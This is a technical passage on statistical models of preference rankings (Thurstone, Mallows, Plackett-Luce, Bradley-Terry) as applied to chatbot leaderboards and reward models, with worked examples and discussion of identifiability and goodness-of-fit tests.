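The covariance had little effect on the order of the chatbots. The rank correlation between any two of the 30 versions was at least 0.96, so they agreed on the order of at least 98% of pairs, and the top places were stable. Ameli and colleagues also grouped the chatbots into tiers by the size of their standardized score gaps, and the tiers closely followed the leaderboard. Those gaps already include the difference in scores, so the tiers are not separate evidence that some chatbots share noise.

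### What votes on pairs cannot identify

The covariance model may also have failed to predict better because votes on pairs contain too little information about correlation. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied a Thurstone model with an unrestricted covariance matrix (the "correlated probit"). They proved that for any three or more items, infinitely many combinations of scores and covariances produce exactly the same win rate in every pair, even after fixing the arbitrary zero point and unit of the scores.

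The clearest case is when all items have equal scores. The difference between two impressions is then symmetric around zero, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariance, and more pairwise votes would not help estimate the covariance.

Unequal scores do not solve the problem. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, with independent noise of variance 1 on each score, so each of the three differences has a variance of 2. If A's lead over B is instead 0.6, its lead over C becomes 1.1, and giving those two differences variances of 2.88 and 2.42 keeps every ratio of gap to standard deviation the same. A still beats B in 63.8% of votes and C in 76.0%, so the votes cannot distinguish between the two sets of scores and variances.

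This example also contradicts a claim by Ameli and colleagues that the variance of each difference is identifiable. They show that covariance matrices fit the votes equally well if they give the same variances of differences, but not that matrices giving different variances must fit worse. Their three-factor restriction may rule out most of the alternatives, since it leaves 645 parameters to fit 3,455 pairs, but they do not prove this.

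Choices among three items supply the missing information. Return to equal scores and unit noise, and let B and C have a correlation of 0.5 while A is independent of both. Each pair still splits evenly. But A comes first out of three with probability

1/4 + arcsin(0.75) / 2π = 38.5%,

while B and C each come first 30.8% of the time. If all three were independent, each would come first a third of the time. When B and C share a good moment they compete with each other, and when they share a bad one A faces two weak rivals.

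The general proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues is geometric. It represents three items as the corners of a triangle, where the length of each side is the standard deviation of the difference between two items. Votes on pairs determine each score gap only as a multiple of the corresponding side. The rate at which A comes first depends on the correlation between its lead over B and its lead over C, which is the cosine of the angle at A. The three items' first-place rates therefore give all three angles, which fix the triangle's shape but leave its size arbitrary. With more items, a side shared by two triangles must have the same length in both, so choosing one unit sets the size of every triangle.

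The proof uses the probabilities of full rankings of three items, which analysts can calculate from best-of-three choices and pairwise win rates. Best-of-three choices alone are not enough when the set has exactly three items, because they give only two independent rates for four unknowns.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an algorithm that estimates every score and covariance to within ε from rankings of three items. The number of rankings it needs grows as n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, because each pair has to appear in roughly 1/ε² rankings, there are about n²/2 pairs, and each ranking covers only three of them. For 129 chatbots and ε = 0.1, n²/ε² is about 1.7 million, but the guarantee requires far more rankings because it also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the least likely order in any set of three. Even in the best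 case, when all six orders are equally likely, that factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸.

### Sushi, jokes and films

The same researchers tested whether correlations help predict real choices. They took six items that one person had ranked or rated, gave the model the order of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. A correlated model can use the order of the first four as a clue to that person's taste. Plackett-Luce, which the researchers call logit, ignores that order because its assumptions make it irrelevant.

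In simulations with equal average scores and strong correlations, logit was right 50% of the time. The correlated probit was right 79% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices, but was no better than guessing when trained on pairs. It also estimated nonzero correlations in simulated data that had none, and its estimates could depend on the starting values.

The gains on real data were much smaller:

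| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, everyone ranked the same items | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Sushi, larger set | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over logit modest and attribute its small size to large differences in the items' average appeal. The gain might be larger in held-out log loss than in accuracy. Learning correlations from pairs had a more consistent effect, making predictions worse than logit on all five datasets.

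Correlations can still matter for decisions that involve several items. When the researchers used the models to choose a two-item sushi menu, the logit menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The menu from the probit trained on best-of-three choices had sea urchin, which divides people, instead of fatty tuna, and more of the test group had their favourite on that menu.

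None of these tests used AI outputs. The correlations also come mostly from stable differences in taste between people, and they help because the data include several choices by the same person. On Arena, an analyst often has only one vote from a visitor and so has no earlier choices to learn from.

### Reward models with a mean and a variance

Some reward models use a simpler Thurstone model without correlations. A neural network reads a prompt and an answer and produces two numbers, a mean r and a standard deviation s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

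Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

and training maximizes the likelihood of the votes, as with Bradley-Terry. The attraction is a richer account of disagreement. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, Bradley-Terry has to conclude that the two are close in quality. The Thurstone version can also describe a large gap on which impressions vary widely.

Votes on pairs also leave the scale of the means and standard deviations undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying them all by the same number changes no win probability. A convention could fix one multiplier shared by all prompts, but both answers in a vote respond to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ between prompts. The votes therefore can't show whether answers to one prompt are more divisive than answers to another, except through the network's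 tendency to treat similar prompts alike.

Their remedy is to label single answers as well as pairs. Each label records whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the z-values of the probabilities of exceeding them, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that exceeds them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

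Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on datasets in which several judges had compared each pair. The Thurstone version without threshold labels performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. This version's means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that training had not separated them. Adding the labels made the model much more accurate on RewardBench, a curated set of better and worse answers. After training on MultiPref, accuracy was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry, 73.2% for Thurstone without the labels and 80.4% for Thurstone with labels from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

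Results were mixed on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. Among the models trained on MultiPref, Bradley-Terry had the lowest log loss at 0.665, followed by the Thurstone version with labels at 0.672 and the plain Thurstone version at 0.680. Among those trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the version with labels did best at 0.742, compared with 0.862 for Bradley-Terry and 0.932 for plain Thurstone, but all three did worse than a coin toss, which would score 0.693. The labels came from AI judges or an existing reward model, and the Bradley-Terry baselines did not receive them, so some of the gain may come from the extra information about quality rather than from the variance.

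Developers mainly want a variance so that they can make a chatbot cautious about answers whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives that if an answer's uncertain reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², training should use μ − σ²/(2β) as the reward, where β is the same penalty strength as in DPO. With β = 0.1, an answer with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2 gets an effective reward of 0.80. One with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.3 gets 0.65, so the chatbot should prefer the first. Fang and colleagues found that a similar penalty improved the selection of answers, although another reward model, not people, gave the final grades.

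The variance in that rule measures uncertainty about the reward, whereas Thurstone's measures how much impressions vary. *RewardUQ* (2026) separates the two by using Bradley-Terry for the noise in human judgments and adding upper and lower bounds on each reward to reflect limited training data. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) instead describe an answer's reward with several bell curves, meant to capture conflicting preferences, and use each curve's width to measure uncertainty. More votes reduce uncertainty about the reward but not disagreement among readers, so if a developer puts Thurstone's variance into the penalty, it will lower the score of an answer that half of readers love and half dislike, however many people vote on it.

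## The Mallows model

Plackett-Luce and Thurstone models give every item a score. The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, has no scores. Each ranking's probability depends only on its distance from a central ranking, the consensus order of the items:

P(r) = φ^d(r, r₀) / Z.

Here r₀ is the central ranking, d is a distance between rankings, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The dispersion φ is between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of distance multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. When φ is near 0, almost every judge gives the central ranking, and when φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

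The usual choice for d is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Suppose the central ranking is ABC and φ is 0.5. The orders ACB and BAC each reverse one pair, so each is half as likely as ABC. BCA and CAB each reverse two pairs and are a quarter as likely. CBA reverses all three and is an eighth as likely.

### Building a ranking by insertion

The constant Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings. With three items, one order is at distance 0, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so

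Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³ = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²).

For φ = 0.5 this is 2.625, which gives ABC a probability of 1/2.625, or 8/21.

The two factors match the two steps of a simple method for drawing a random ranking. The method starts with A and inserts B either below A, which agrees with the central ranking and has weight 1, or above A, which reverses one pair and has weight φ. With φ = 1/2, B goes below A with probability 1/(1 + φ) = 2/3. The method then inserts C, which reverses no pairs in last place, one in the middle and two in first place. These positions have weights 1, φ and φ², so their probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The order BCA needs B above A and C in the middle, so its probability is 1/3 × 2/7 = 2/21, which matches the formula.

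*Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) credits this method to Jean-Paul Doignon and colleagues and proves that it works for any number of items. Each new item multiplies Z by another factor, the last being 1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1), so a computer can calculate Z without listing all the rankings.

Insertion also explains why the same φ means different things for lists of different lengths. At φ = 0.5, a new item moves up less than one place on average, however long the list is. A ranking drawn from the model therefore reverses, on average, 30% of the pairs among three items, 16% among ten, and only 1.5% among 129 chatbots. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns experimenters about this effect and discusses a normalized model in which φ rises with the number of items. Without such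 an adjustment, we can't compare the dispersion of three-answer and ten-answer rankings.

Mallows explained the model with a judge who compares every pair separately and gets each one wrong with probability p. If the results form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge discards them and starts again. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p). Lu and Boutilier point out that the Marquis de Condorcet described similar noise in 1785, for voters judging which policies were best. At φ = 0.5 the error rate is one third, and a judge of three items would start again 22% of the time. People don't read chatbot answers this way, so the procedure explains the model's assumptions better than it describes human behaviour.

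### Which errors count as small

Under other distances, different errors count as small. The footrule distance adds up how many places each item has moved, and the Spearman distance adds up the squares of those numbers. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps of any two items, adjacent or not, that turns one ranking into the other. The Hamming distance counts the positions where the two rankings have different items. The table shows five rankings and their distances from a central ranking of ABCD.

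| Ranking | Change from ABCD | Kendall | Footrule | Spearman | Cayley | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | Top two exchanged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ABDC | Bottom two exchanged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DBCA | First and last exchanged | 5 | 6 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| BCDA | First moved to last | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| DCBA | Complete reversal | 6 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

Under the Cayley and Hamming distances, swapping the best and worst answers counts as no greater a disagreement than swapping two neighbours, which is hard to believe of human readers. Irurozki, Calvo and Lozano (2016), in *PerMallows*, consider these distances more natural for problems such as card shuffling and computer vision. We would expect the order BCDA from a reader who spots a serious error in answer A but otherwise agrees with everyone. The Hamming distance rates that reader's disagreement as equal to a complete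 reversal of the order, while the Kendall distance places it halfway between full agreement and full reversal. The Spearman distance differs from the footrule mainly because it gives more weight to a few large moves than to many small ones, so it separates DBCA from BCDA.

The Kendall distance is also convenient because its constant Z has a simple formula. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, note that the footrule and Spearman distances have no such formula. Exact calculations for these rely on published counts of the rankings at each distance, which go up to 50 items for the footrule and 14 for Spearman. For more items, Vitelli and colleagues approximate Z by simulation. Kendall's advantage hardly matters when people rank four answers, because Z can then be calculated exactly for all three distances.

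All five distances treat a swap at the top of a ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. Readers probably take more care over which answer is best than over which is second worst. The generalized Mallows model, which Irurozki and colleagues also describe, allows for this by giving each position its own dispersion.

### Side by side with Plackett-Luce

With φ = 0.5, the Mallows model is very close to the Plackett-Luce model with weights of 4, 2 and 1:

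| Order | Kendall distance | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Plackett-Luce, weights 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8/21 | 8/21 |
| ACB | 1 | 4/21 | 4/21 |
| BAC | 1 | 4/21 | 8/35 |
| BCA | 2 | 2/21 | 2/35 |
| CAB | 2 | 2/21 | 2/21 |
| CBA | 3 | 1/21 | 1/21 |

The two models differ only on the orders that start with B. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) describes both models as a series of choices from the top down, which shows why. In the Mallows model, an item's chance of coming next is proportional to φ^m, where m is the number of remaining items above it in the central ranking. For the first choice, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, or 4 to 2 to 1. If B comes first, Plackett-Luce keeps the odds of A against C at 4 to 1, but in the Mallows model they fall to 2 to 1 because only A is now above C. The Mallows model therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

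Telling these two models apart takes many rankings. Suppose Plackett-Luce is correct. Each BAC ranking adds ln(6/5), or 0.182, to its lead in log-likelihood, and each BCA ranking subtracts ln(5/3), or 0.511. The other four orders change nothing. The average gain per ranking is

8/35 × 0.182 − 2/35 × 0.511 = 0.0125 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. A lead of 3, which makes the data 20 times as likely under the correct model, takes about 240 rankings on average. Luck matters too, and after 240 rankings the wrong model would still be ahead about one time in ten. If the Mallows model is correct, the gain is 0.0139 nats and 215 rankings are enough. An analyst who refits the Plackett-Luce weights to the Mallows data can close about a quarter of that gap, which raises the number to around 280.

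Votes on pairs also provide some evidence. In the Mallows rankings, A is above B two thirds of the time and B is above C two thirds of the time, just as in Plackett-Luce. But A is above C in 16/21 of the rankings, or 76%, whereas the product rule requires 80%.

This example makes the models look more alike than they usually are, because weights of 4, 2 and 1 put equal gaps between neighbouring scores. With weights of 9, 1.5 and 1, A beats B 86% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The best-fitting Mallows model has φ = 0.34 and puts both rates at 75%. The evidence against it is 0.087 nats per ranking, so a lead of 3 nats takes only about 35 rankings.

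### The case for using order alone

The main argument for the Mallows model is that it assumes less about the data. When a person ranks A above B, the ranking does not show how much better they think A is. Plackett-Luce estimates that gap from how often people agree, which assumes that agreement reflects a difference in quality. The Mallows model does not estimate the gap. Tang and Feng argue that relying on relative position alone makes their version of the model somewhat robust to misspecification and noisy feedback.

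The model also has an explicit parameter, φ, for disagreement. Two groups of readers can have the same central ranking of four chatbots, with φ = 0.2 in one group and φ = 0.8 in the other. Plackett-Luce can describe this difference by stretching or shrinking all the scores, but the scores then combine the strength of the consensus with the gaps in quality.

Like the Thurstone models, the Mallows model makes no assumption about whether judges pick the best answer first or discard the worst first, because reversing both rankings leaves the Kendall distance between them unchanged.

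The Mallows model has few parameters. For four answers, it needs a central order, chosen from 24, and one number for the spread, while Plackett-Luce needs three free scores. Irurozki and colleagues compare it to the normal distribution, which also has a centre and a spread. The comparison is fair for the model's structure, but the central limit theorem explains why the normal distribution appears so often, and there is no equally general reason to expect human rankings to follow the Mallows model.

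### Finding the central ranking

The maximum-likelihood central ranking is the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to the observed rankings, the same order that Kemeny's rule selects in voting theory. When there are few items, a computer can try every order. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did this for five AI models, which have 120 possible orders, using 15,000 rankings, and then found φ with a one-dimensional search. The central ranking was the same in all 1,000 refits to resampled data. Trying every order is infeasible for 129 chatbots, because the number of possible orders has 218 digits.

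The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A fast general method would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even with only three rankings to combine, a question that had been open for 25 years. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the key construction in about four hours, building on an earlier result for five rankings. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result and extended it to the central ranking of a Mallows model with a fixed dispersion.

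These proofs concern the worst case. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, sorting the items by majority preference gives the best central ranking directly. Madarasi notes that cycles are impossible when more than two thirds of the rankings agree on every pair. Rankings drawn from a Mallows model will also have no cycles if there are enough of them, since each majority will match the central ranking. The hard cases arise when items are close together or preferences form a cycle, and a single consensus order is not very informative in those cases.

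Votes on pairs can also make the Mallows likelihood hard to calculate. When one person has voted on several pairs, the likelihood is the total probability of all the rankings that agree with those votes. Lu and Boutilier prove that calculating this total is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, and they estimate it by random sampling instead. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is easier to calculate because it needs only one multiplication per vote.

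### No gaps between neighbours

The more serious problem for human judgments is that the model cannot represent how far apart two adjacent items are. Under the Kendall distance, every item beats the one ranked just below it with the same probability, 1/(1 + φ). A developer whose chatbot is in second place therefore can't learn from the central ranking whether it trails the leader narrowly or widely. With the weights of 9, 1.5 and 1, the fitted model understated A's chance of beating B by 11 percentage points and overstated B's chance of beating C by 15.

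Using separate dispersions helps, but the Mallows model is then no longer simpler than Plackett-Luce. For three items, Lu and Boutilier's insertion method can use one φ for placing B and another for placing C, which gives the model two adjustable numbers, as many as Plackett-Luce has free scores.

The central ranking also has to put every item above or below every other, even when two items are equally good or not comparable. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, replace it with a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked, and model the errors with Mallows noise. Their model fitted lists of bishops who witnessed twelfth-century legal documents better than models with a strict order did. It would also suit chatbot answers that are good in different ways.

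### A separate dispersion for each prompt

People agree more about the answer to "1 + 1 = ?" than about the best American city to live in, so *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lets the dispersion φ(x) depend on the prompt x. It uses this dispersion to modify DPO in two versions, one based on the Spearman distance and the other on the Kendall distance.

The Spearman version assumes that an answer beats one k places below it with probability σ(−2k ln φ(x)), where σ is the logistic function. A prompt has endless possible answers, so nobody knows how many places separate two of them. Chen and colleagues replace k with the difference Δ between the rewards that DPO infers for the two answers. The loss for a vote becomes

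−ln σ( −2 ln φ(x) · Δ ),

where Δ is positive when the chatbot favours the winner. With Δ = 1, the model expects the favoured answer to win 92% of votes if φ(x) is 0.3, but only 55% if φ(x) is 0.9. At φ(x) = 0.61, the multiplier is 1 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

This is Bradley-Terry with a different decisiveness for each prompt. Replacing k with Δ reintroduces a scale of quality, which the Mallows model lacks, so the result is no longer a model of order alone. If the method trains better chatbots, that is evidence for letting decisiveness vary between prompts, but little evidence about whether people's judgments depend only on rank.

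The Kendall version uses the exact chance that a Mallows ranking puts an item above one k places below it:

(k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

At φ = 0.5 this gives 67% for neighbours, 76% for items two places apart and 84% for items three places apart. Chen and colleagues again replace k with the reward difference. But the formula is meant for whole numbers of places, and reward differences can fall between them. As the reward difference crosses zero, the predicted win rate jumps from 44% to 56%, so the model never predicts a nearly even split between two answers with almost identical rewards.

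The method also needs a value of φ(x) for every prompt. Estimating it from votes is difficult because most prompts have only a few and, as with the Thurstone reward models, votes on pairs leave each prompt's scale undetermined. Chen and colleagues use the language model's own uncertainty instead. At each point in the two answers, the model has a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain it is. They average this entropy, divide it by its largest possible value to get a number h between 0 and 1, and estimate

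−ln φ(x) ≈ −c · ln h.

The constant c sets the average multiplier in the dataset to 1, as in ordinary DPO. Both h and φ(x) are close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of every token, and equal 1 when all tokens are equally likely. A prompt with h = 0.1 gets a multiplier 1.9 times that of a prompt with h = 0.3.

Uncertainty about the next word is a doubtful measure of human disagreement. A factual question can have one right answer that can be phrased in many ways, while a chatbot may answer a divisive question with the same stock sentences every time. Chen and colleagues tested the estimate on rankings simulated from a Mallows model, and it matched the true dispersion. They also found that it varied more across prompts in a dialogue dataset than in one of film reviews, and concluded that human preferences are more dispersed in dialogue. That conclusion already assumes that next-word uncertainty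 tracks human disagreement, so it can't be used as evidence that it does. A direct test would compare the estimate with how often people disagree about answers to the same prompt. MultiPref could be used for this because it has four judges for every pair.

### The reverse-major-index model

Under the Kendall distance, the chance that a judge picks a given answer from a displayed set is a sum over complete rankings, with no simple formula when the set leaves out some of the items. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, solve this by replacing the Kendall distance with the reverse major index, which compares only neighbouring items in the observed ranking. If the items in places i and i + 1 are in the wrong order, the index adds n − i, where n is the number of items. With three items, a wrong pair at the top adds 2 and a wrong pair at the bottom adds 1.

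The choice probabilities then become very simple. When m answers are on display, the chance of picking one that has j better-ranked answers beside it is

φ^j / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

With four answers and φ = 0.5, the probabilities of being chosen as best are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. If the second-best answer is removed, the other three take the top three places, and their probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. In a vote between two answers, the better-ranked one wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart they are in the ranking. On a leaderboard, the model would predict that the top chatbot beats the second exactly as often as it beats the last.

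Finding the central ranking is still hard in general, but Feng and Tang report solutions for 100 items within 2% of the optimum in under five minutes. They also argue that extra weight on errors near the top suits human preferences. However, the way the model measures distance makes it less believable for complete rankings than for single picks. BAC, which swaps the top two items, is at distance 2 from the central ranking ABC, while BCA, which drops the best item to last place, is only at distance 1. At φ = 0.5, the model therefore predicts that judges who put B first will place C above A two times out of three.

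Tang and Feng adapt it to language models, with a dispersion for each prompt and an entropy estimate like the one in *MallowsPO*. Under the formula above, the loss for a pick is −ln φ(x) times the number of displayed answers that the chatbot ranks above the chosen one, plus a term that does not depend on the ranking. A count changes in sudden jumps, which gives training no direction to follow, so they replace each jump with a logistic curve. For a vote between two answers, the loss is

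−ln φ(x) · σ(−Δ),

with Δ the reward difference as before.

This loss has an upper limit, unlike Bradley-Terry's. Suppose the chatbot gives the losing answer a reward 5 points above the winner's. The Bradley-Terry loss is 5.01, and its gradient with respect to the rewards is close to its maximum. With −ln φ(x) = 1, the smoothed loss is 0.99 and its gradient is about 150 times smaller. A careless vote can therefore do little damage, but a careful vote that exposes a bad mistake by the chatbot has just as little effect. Any gain from training this way could come from the upper limit alone, even if people's judgments don't follow the reverse-major-index model.

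## How win rates rise with the quality gap

In all the ranking models, the better item is more likely to win, but the models differ in how fast its chance of winning rises as the quality gap widens. For example, suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 73.1% of votes, B beats chatbot C in 73.1%, and both rates are known exactly. Each model then predicts how often A beats C.

### Four predictions from the same two win rates

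If A beats B in 73.1% of votes and B beats C at the same rate, each pair has log-odds of 1 under Bradley-Terry. A then has log-odds of 2 against C and wins 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88.1% of votes. Under Thurstone's Case V, 73.1% corresponds to a z-value of 0.616, so A has a z-value of 1.232 against C and wins Φ(1.232) = 89.1% of votes.

In the Mallows model with the Kendall distance, each item beats the next one in the central ranking with probability 1/(1 + φ), so φ has to be 1/e, or 0.368. With three items, A is above C in the orders ABC, ACB and BAC, which have weights 1, φ and φ. A therefore beats C with probability

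(1 + 2φ) / [(1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)] = 84.4%.

The reverse-major-index version ignores how far apart two items are, so its prediction for A against C is 73.1% again.

The last column of the table shows how many votes on A against C are needed for an 80% chance of rejecting each rival model at the 5% significance level, assuming Bradley-Terry is correct.

| Model | A beats C | Votes needed to reject it |
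|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88.1% | – |
| Thurstone, Case V | 89.1% | 7,400 |
| Mallows, Kendall distance | 84.4% | 720 |
| Mallows, reverse major index | 73.1% | 60 |

If Case V is correct instead, rejecting Bradley-Terry takes about 7,700 votes. These figures are too low in practice because they assume the other two win rates are known. An analyst who has to estimate all three needs about 15,000 votes on each pair to distinguish Bradley-Terry from Case V. In the Arena log that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes averaged about 430 each.

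The number of votes needed to tell Plackett-Luce from Thurstone also depends on how one-sided the matchups are. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the models predict that A beats C 69.2% and 69.4% of the time respectively, and separating them takes more than 700,000 votes. If both win rates are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and just over 1,000 votes are enough. One-sided matchups are therefore the most informative about how win rates rise with the quality gap, but Arena favours close contests because they are better for ranking.

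### Makur and Singh's test

Pooling many pairs is the obvious way around the shortage of votes, and Makur and Singh designed their test for this. Their null hypothesis is that some set of scores w satisfies p_ij = F(w_i − w_j) for every pair, where F is a curve chosen in advance. The alternative is that even the best scores leave an error of at least ε, defined as

(1/n) · √Σ (p_ij − F(w_i − w_j))²,

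which is roughly the typical error in a predicted win rate.

The test splits each pair's votes in half. The first half is used to estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, and the second half to check the predictions. If an item won Z of its k votes in the second half and the fitted model predicted a win rate of F̂, the pair contributes

Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) + F̂² − 2F̂Z/k

to the test statistic T. This expression estimates the squared error of the prediction without counting the random noise in the votes. For example, suppose the model predicts 60% and the item wins 65 of 100 votes. The squared difference is 0.0025, but chance alone accounts for most of it, and the pair adds only 0.0002 to T.

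Makur and Singh set the threshold at the 95th percentile of T across 400 datasets simulated from the model. They proved that when every pair of n items has k votes, no other test can improve on the detection limit of order 1/√(nk). More items lower this limit because the number of pairs grows like n², while the number of scores grows like n. The best possible limit is less certain when few pairs have votes. If each item is compared with only two others, in a ring, the test still achieves 1/√(nk), but the proof does not rule out a better test that reaches 1/(n√k).

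Makur and Singh then applied the test to Arena votes. They started with the five AI models that appeared most often and added two at a time until they had 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. For each group, they repeated the random split many times and recorded how often T exceeded the threshold, which should happen about 5% of the time if the ranking model is true. T exceeded it in about 10% of the splits with few AI models and about 60% with 21. The results were similar for Bradley-Terry and Case V. Makur and Singh concluded that the Thurstone curve fits the nine most frequent models well and suggested rating chatbots in groups of about nine.

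That recommendation goes further than the results allow. A small group can pass because the model fits or because the test is too weak to detect the misfit. Makur and Singh give 0.75n/k as an approximate threshold for T. With 200 votes per pair, T reaches that threshold when the fitted win rates are off by about 3.1 percentage points with five chatbots, 2.2 with nine and 1.4 with 21. An error of two points per pair could therefore go unnoticed with five chatbots but be detected with 21. The 60% is also not the probability that the model is wrong, since all the splits reuse the same votes.

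The test can also reject a model for reasons other than the shape of its curve. Makur and Singh kept track of which answer appeared first, so if voters favour one side of the screen, that counts as misfit whatever the curve. They also ran the test on basketball results, where both models fitted short spans of seasons but not long ones, probably because teams change over the years.

### Normal or logistic noise

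With the best choice of scale, the normal and logistic curves always differ by less than one percentage point. The remaining misfit on Arena appears to be larger than that. Bakshi and colleagues found that actual win rates varied more than expected by chance, with 1.71 times the expected variance in the 2024 log and 1.13 times in the smaller 2025 release. At 430 votes per pair, a ratio of 1.71 implies an extra error of about two percentage points in a typical pair. The 2025 ratio implies about the same error after adjusting for its smaller number of votes. Switching curves could remove only a small part of this error.

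In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested Bradley-Terry on 1.49 million Arena votes for 129 AI models. They used half the votes to construct extra terms and checked whether these terms improved the fit to the other half. The test did not reject Bradley-Terry when they added the two models' separately estimated ratings. They then gave each model i two new numbers, u_i and v_i, and added the products u_i·v_j and u_j·v_i for a vote between i and j. This time the test rejected Bradley-Terry (p = 0.001).

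The products u_i v_j − u_j v_i can represent cyclic preferences, but they can also compensate for a win-rate curve of the wrong shape. Suppose the true log-odds include a small term in the cube of the score gap. Expanding (s_i − s_j)³ gives −3(s_i²s_j − s_j²s_i) plus terms that each depend on one model alone, and the part in brackets matches the products when u = s² and v = s. The rejection is therefore consistent with either cyclic preferences or a wrongly shaped curve.

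Tang and colleagues also compared several rating systems by how well they predicted each vote from the earlier ones. Elo, the traditional chess system, and Glicko, which adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating, both use the logistic curve. TrueSkill uses the normal curve. The log losses were 0.6607 for Elo, 0.6602 for Glicko and 0.6611 for TrueSkill. The two logistic systems predicted slightly better, but the gap between them is larger than the gap between Elo and TrueSkill, so the rules for updating ratings matter at least as much as the curve. In games, TrueSkill was the best of the three for chess, tennis and Go, but the worst for StarCraft.

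A system that assumed no curve and used each pair's own past win rate did worse than all three on Arena, with a loss of 0.6619. This shows that assuming a slightly wrong curve hurts predictions less than assuming none. It doesn't prove that any particular curve is right, because the system's poor result could come from having to learn thousands of win rates separately.

Bakshi and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the shape by comparing direct and indirect results for pairs of AI models that shared at least three opponents. Under Bradley-Terry, direct log-odds should rise one for one with indirect log-odds. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, but the curve was steeper for models from the same family.

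Normal noise, as in Case V, predicts a slightly different pattern, in which log-odds rise faster and faster as the gap widens. Two closely matched chatbots share many opponents that are clearly stronger or weaker than both, and results against those opponents would exaggerate the small gap between the two. If both beat a shared opponent about 73% of the time, the slope should be about 0.95. Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 1.08 among the fifth of unrelated pairs with the smallest gaps, which departs from Bradley-Terry in the opposite direction. This is only weak evidence for logistic over normal noise, because they give no margin of error and mixing different groups of voters can also flatten the curve at large gaps.

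Ameli and colleagues give the usual reasons for preferring the logistic curve: it is easier to compute, and its heavier tails fit real data better. Heavier tails mean more upsets in one-sided matchups, such as a 1.2% chance instead of 0.5% in the example with steps of 90%. Careless votes would also produce more upsets. Suppose the noise is normal but 2% of votes are random clicks. A then beats B, and B beats C, in 89.2% of votes instead of 90%, and A beats C in 98.5%. Given the two 89.2% win rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C in 98.6% of votes, while Case V predicts 99.3%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the noise is logistic. One-sided matchups are therefore the most sensitive to careless voting, although they are also the most useful for telling the two curves apart.

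### Learning the curve from data

An analyst can also estimate the curve instead of choosing one. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting the scores with the curve held fixed and fitting the curve with the scores held fixed. The curve can take any shape that never falls as the gap widens and treats the two sides symmetrically. If score gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 go with win rates of 55%, 62% and 60%, the win rate falls between the last two gaps, so the method replaces both rates with their average, 61%.

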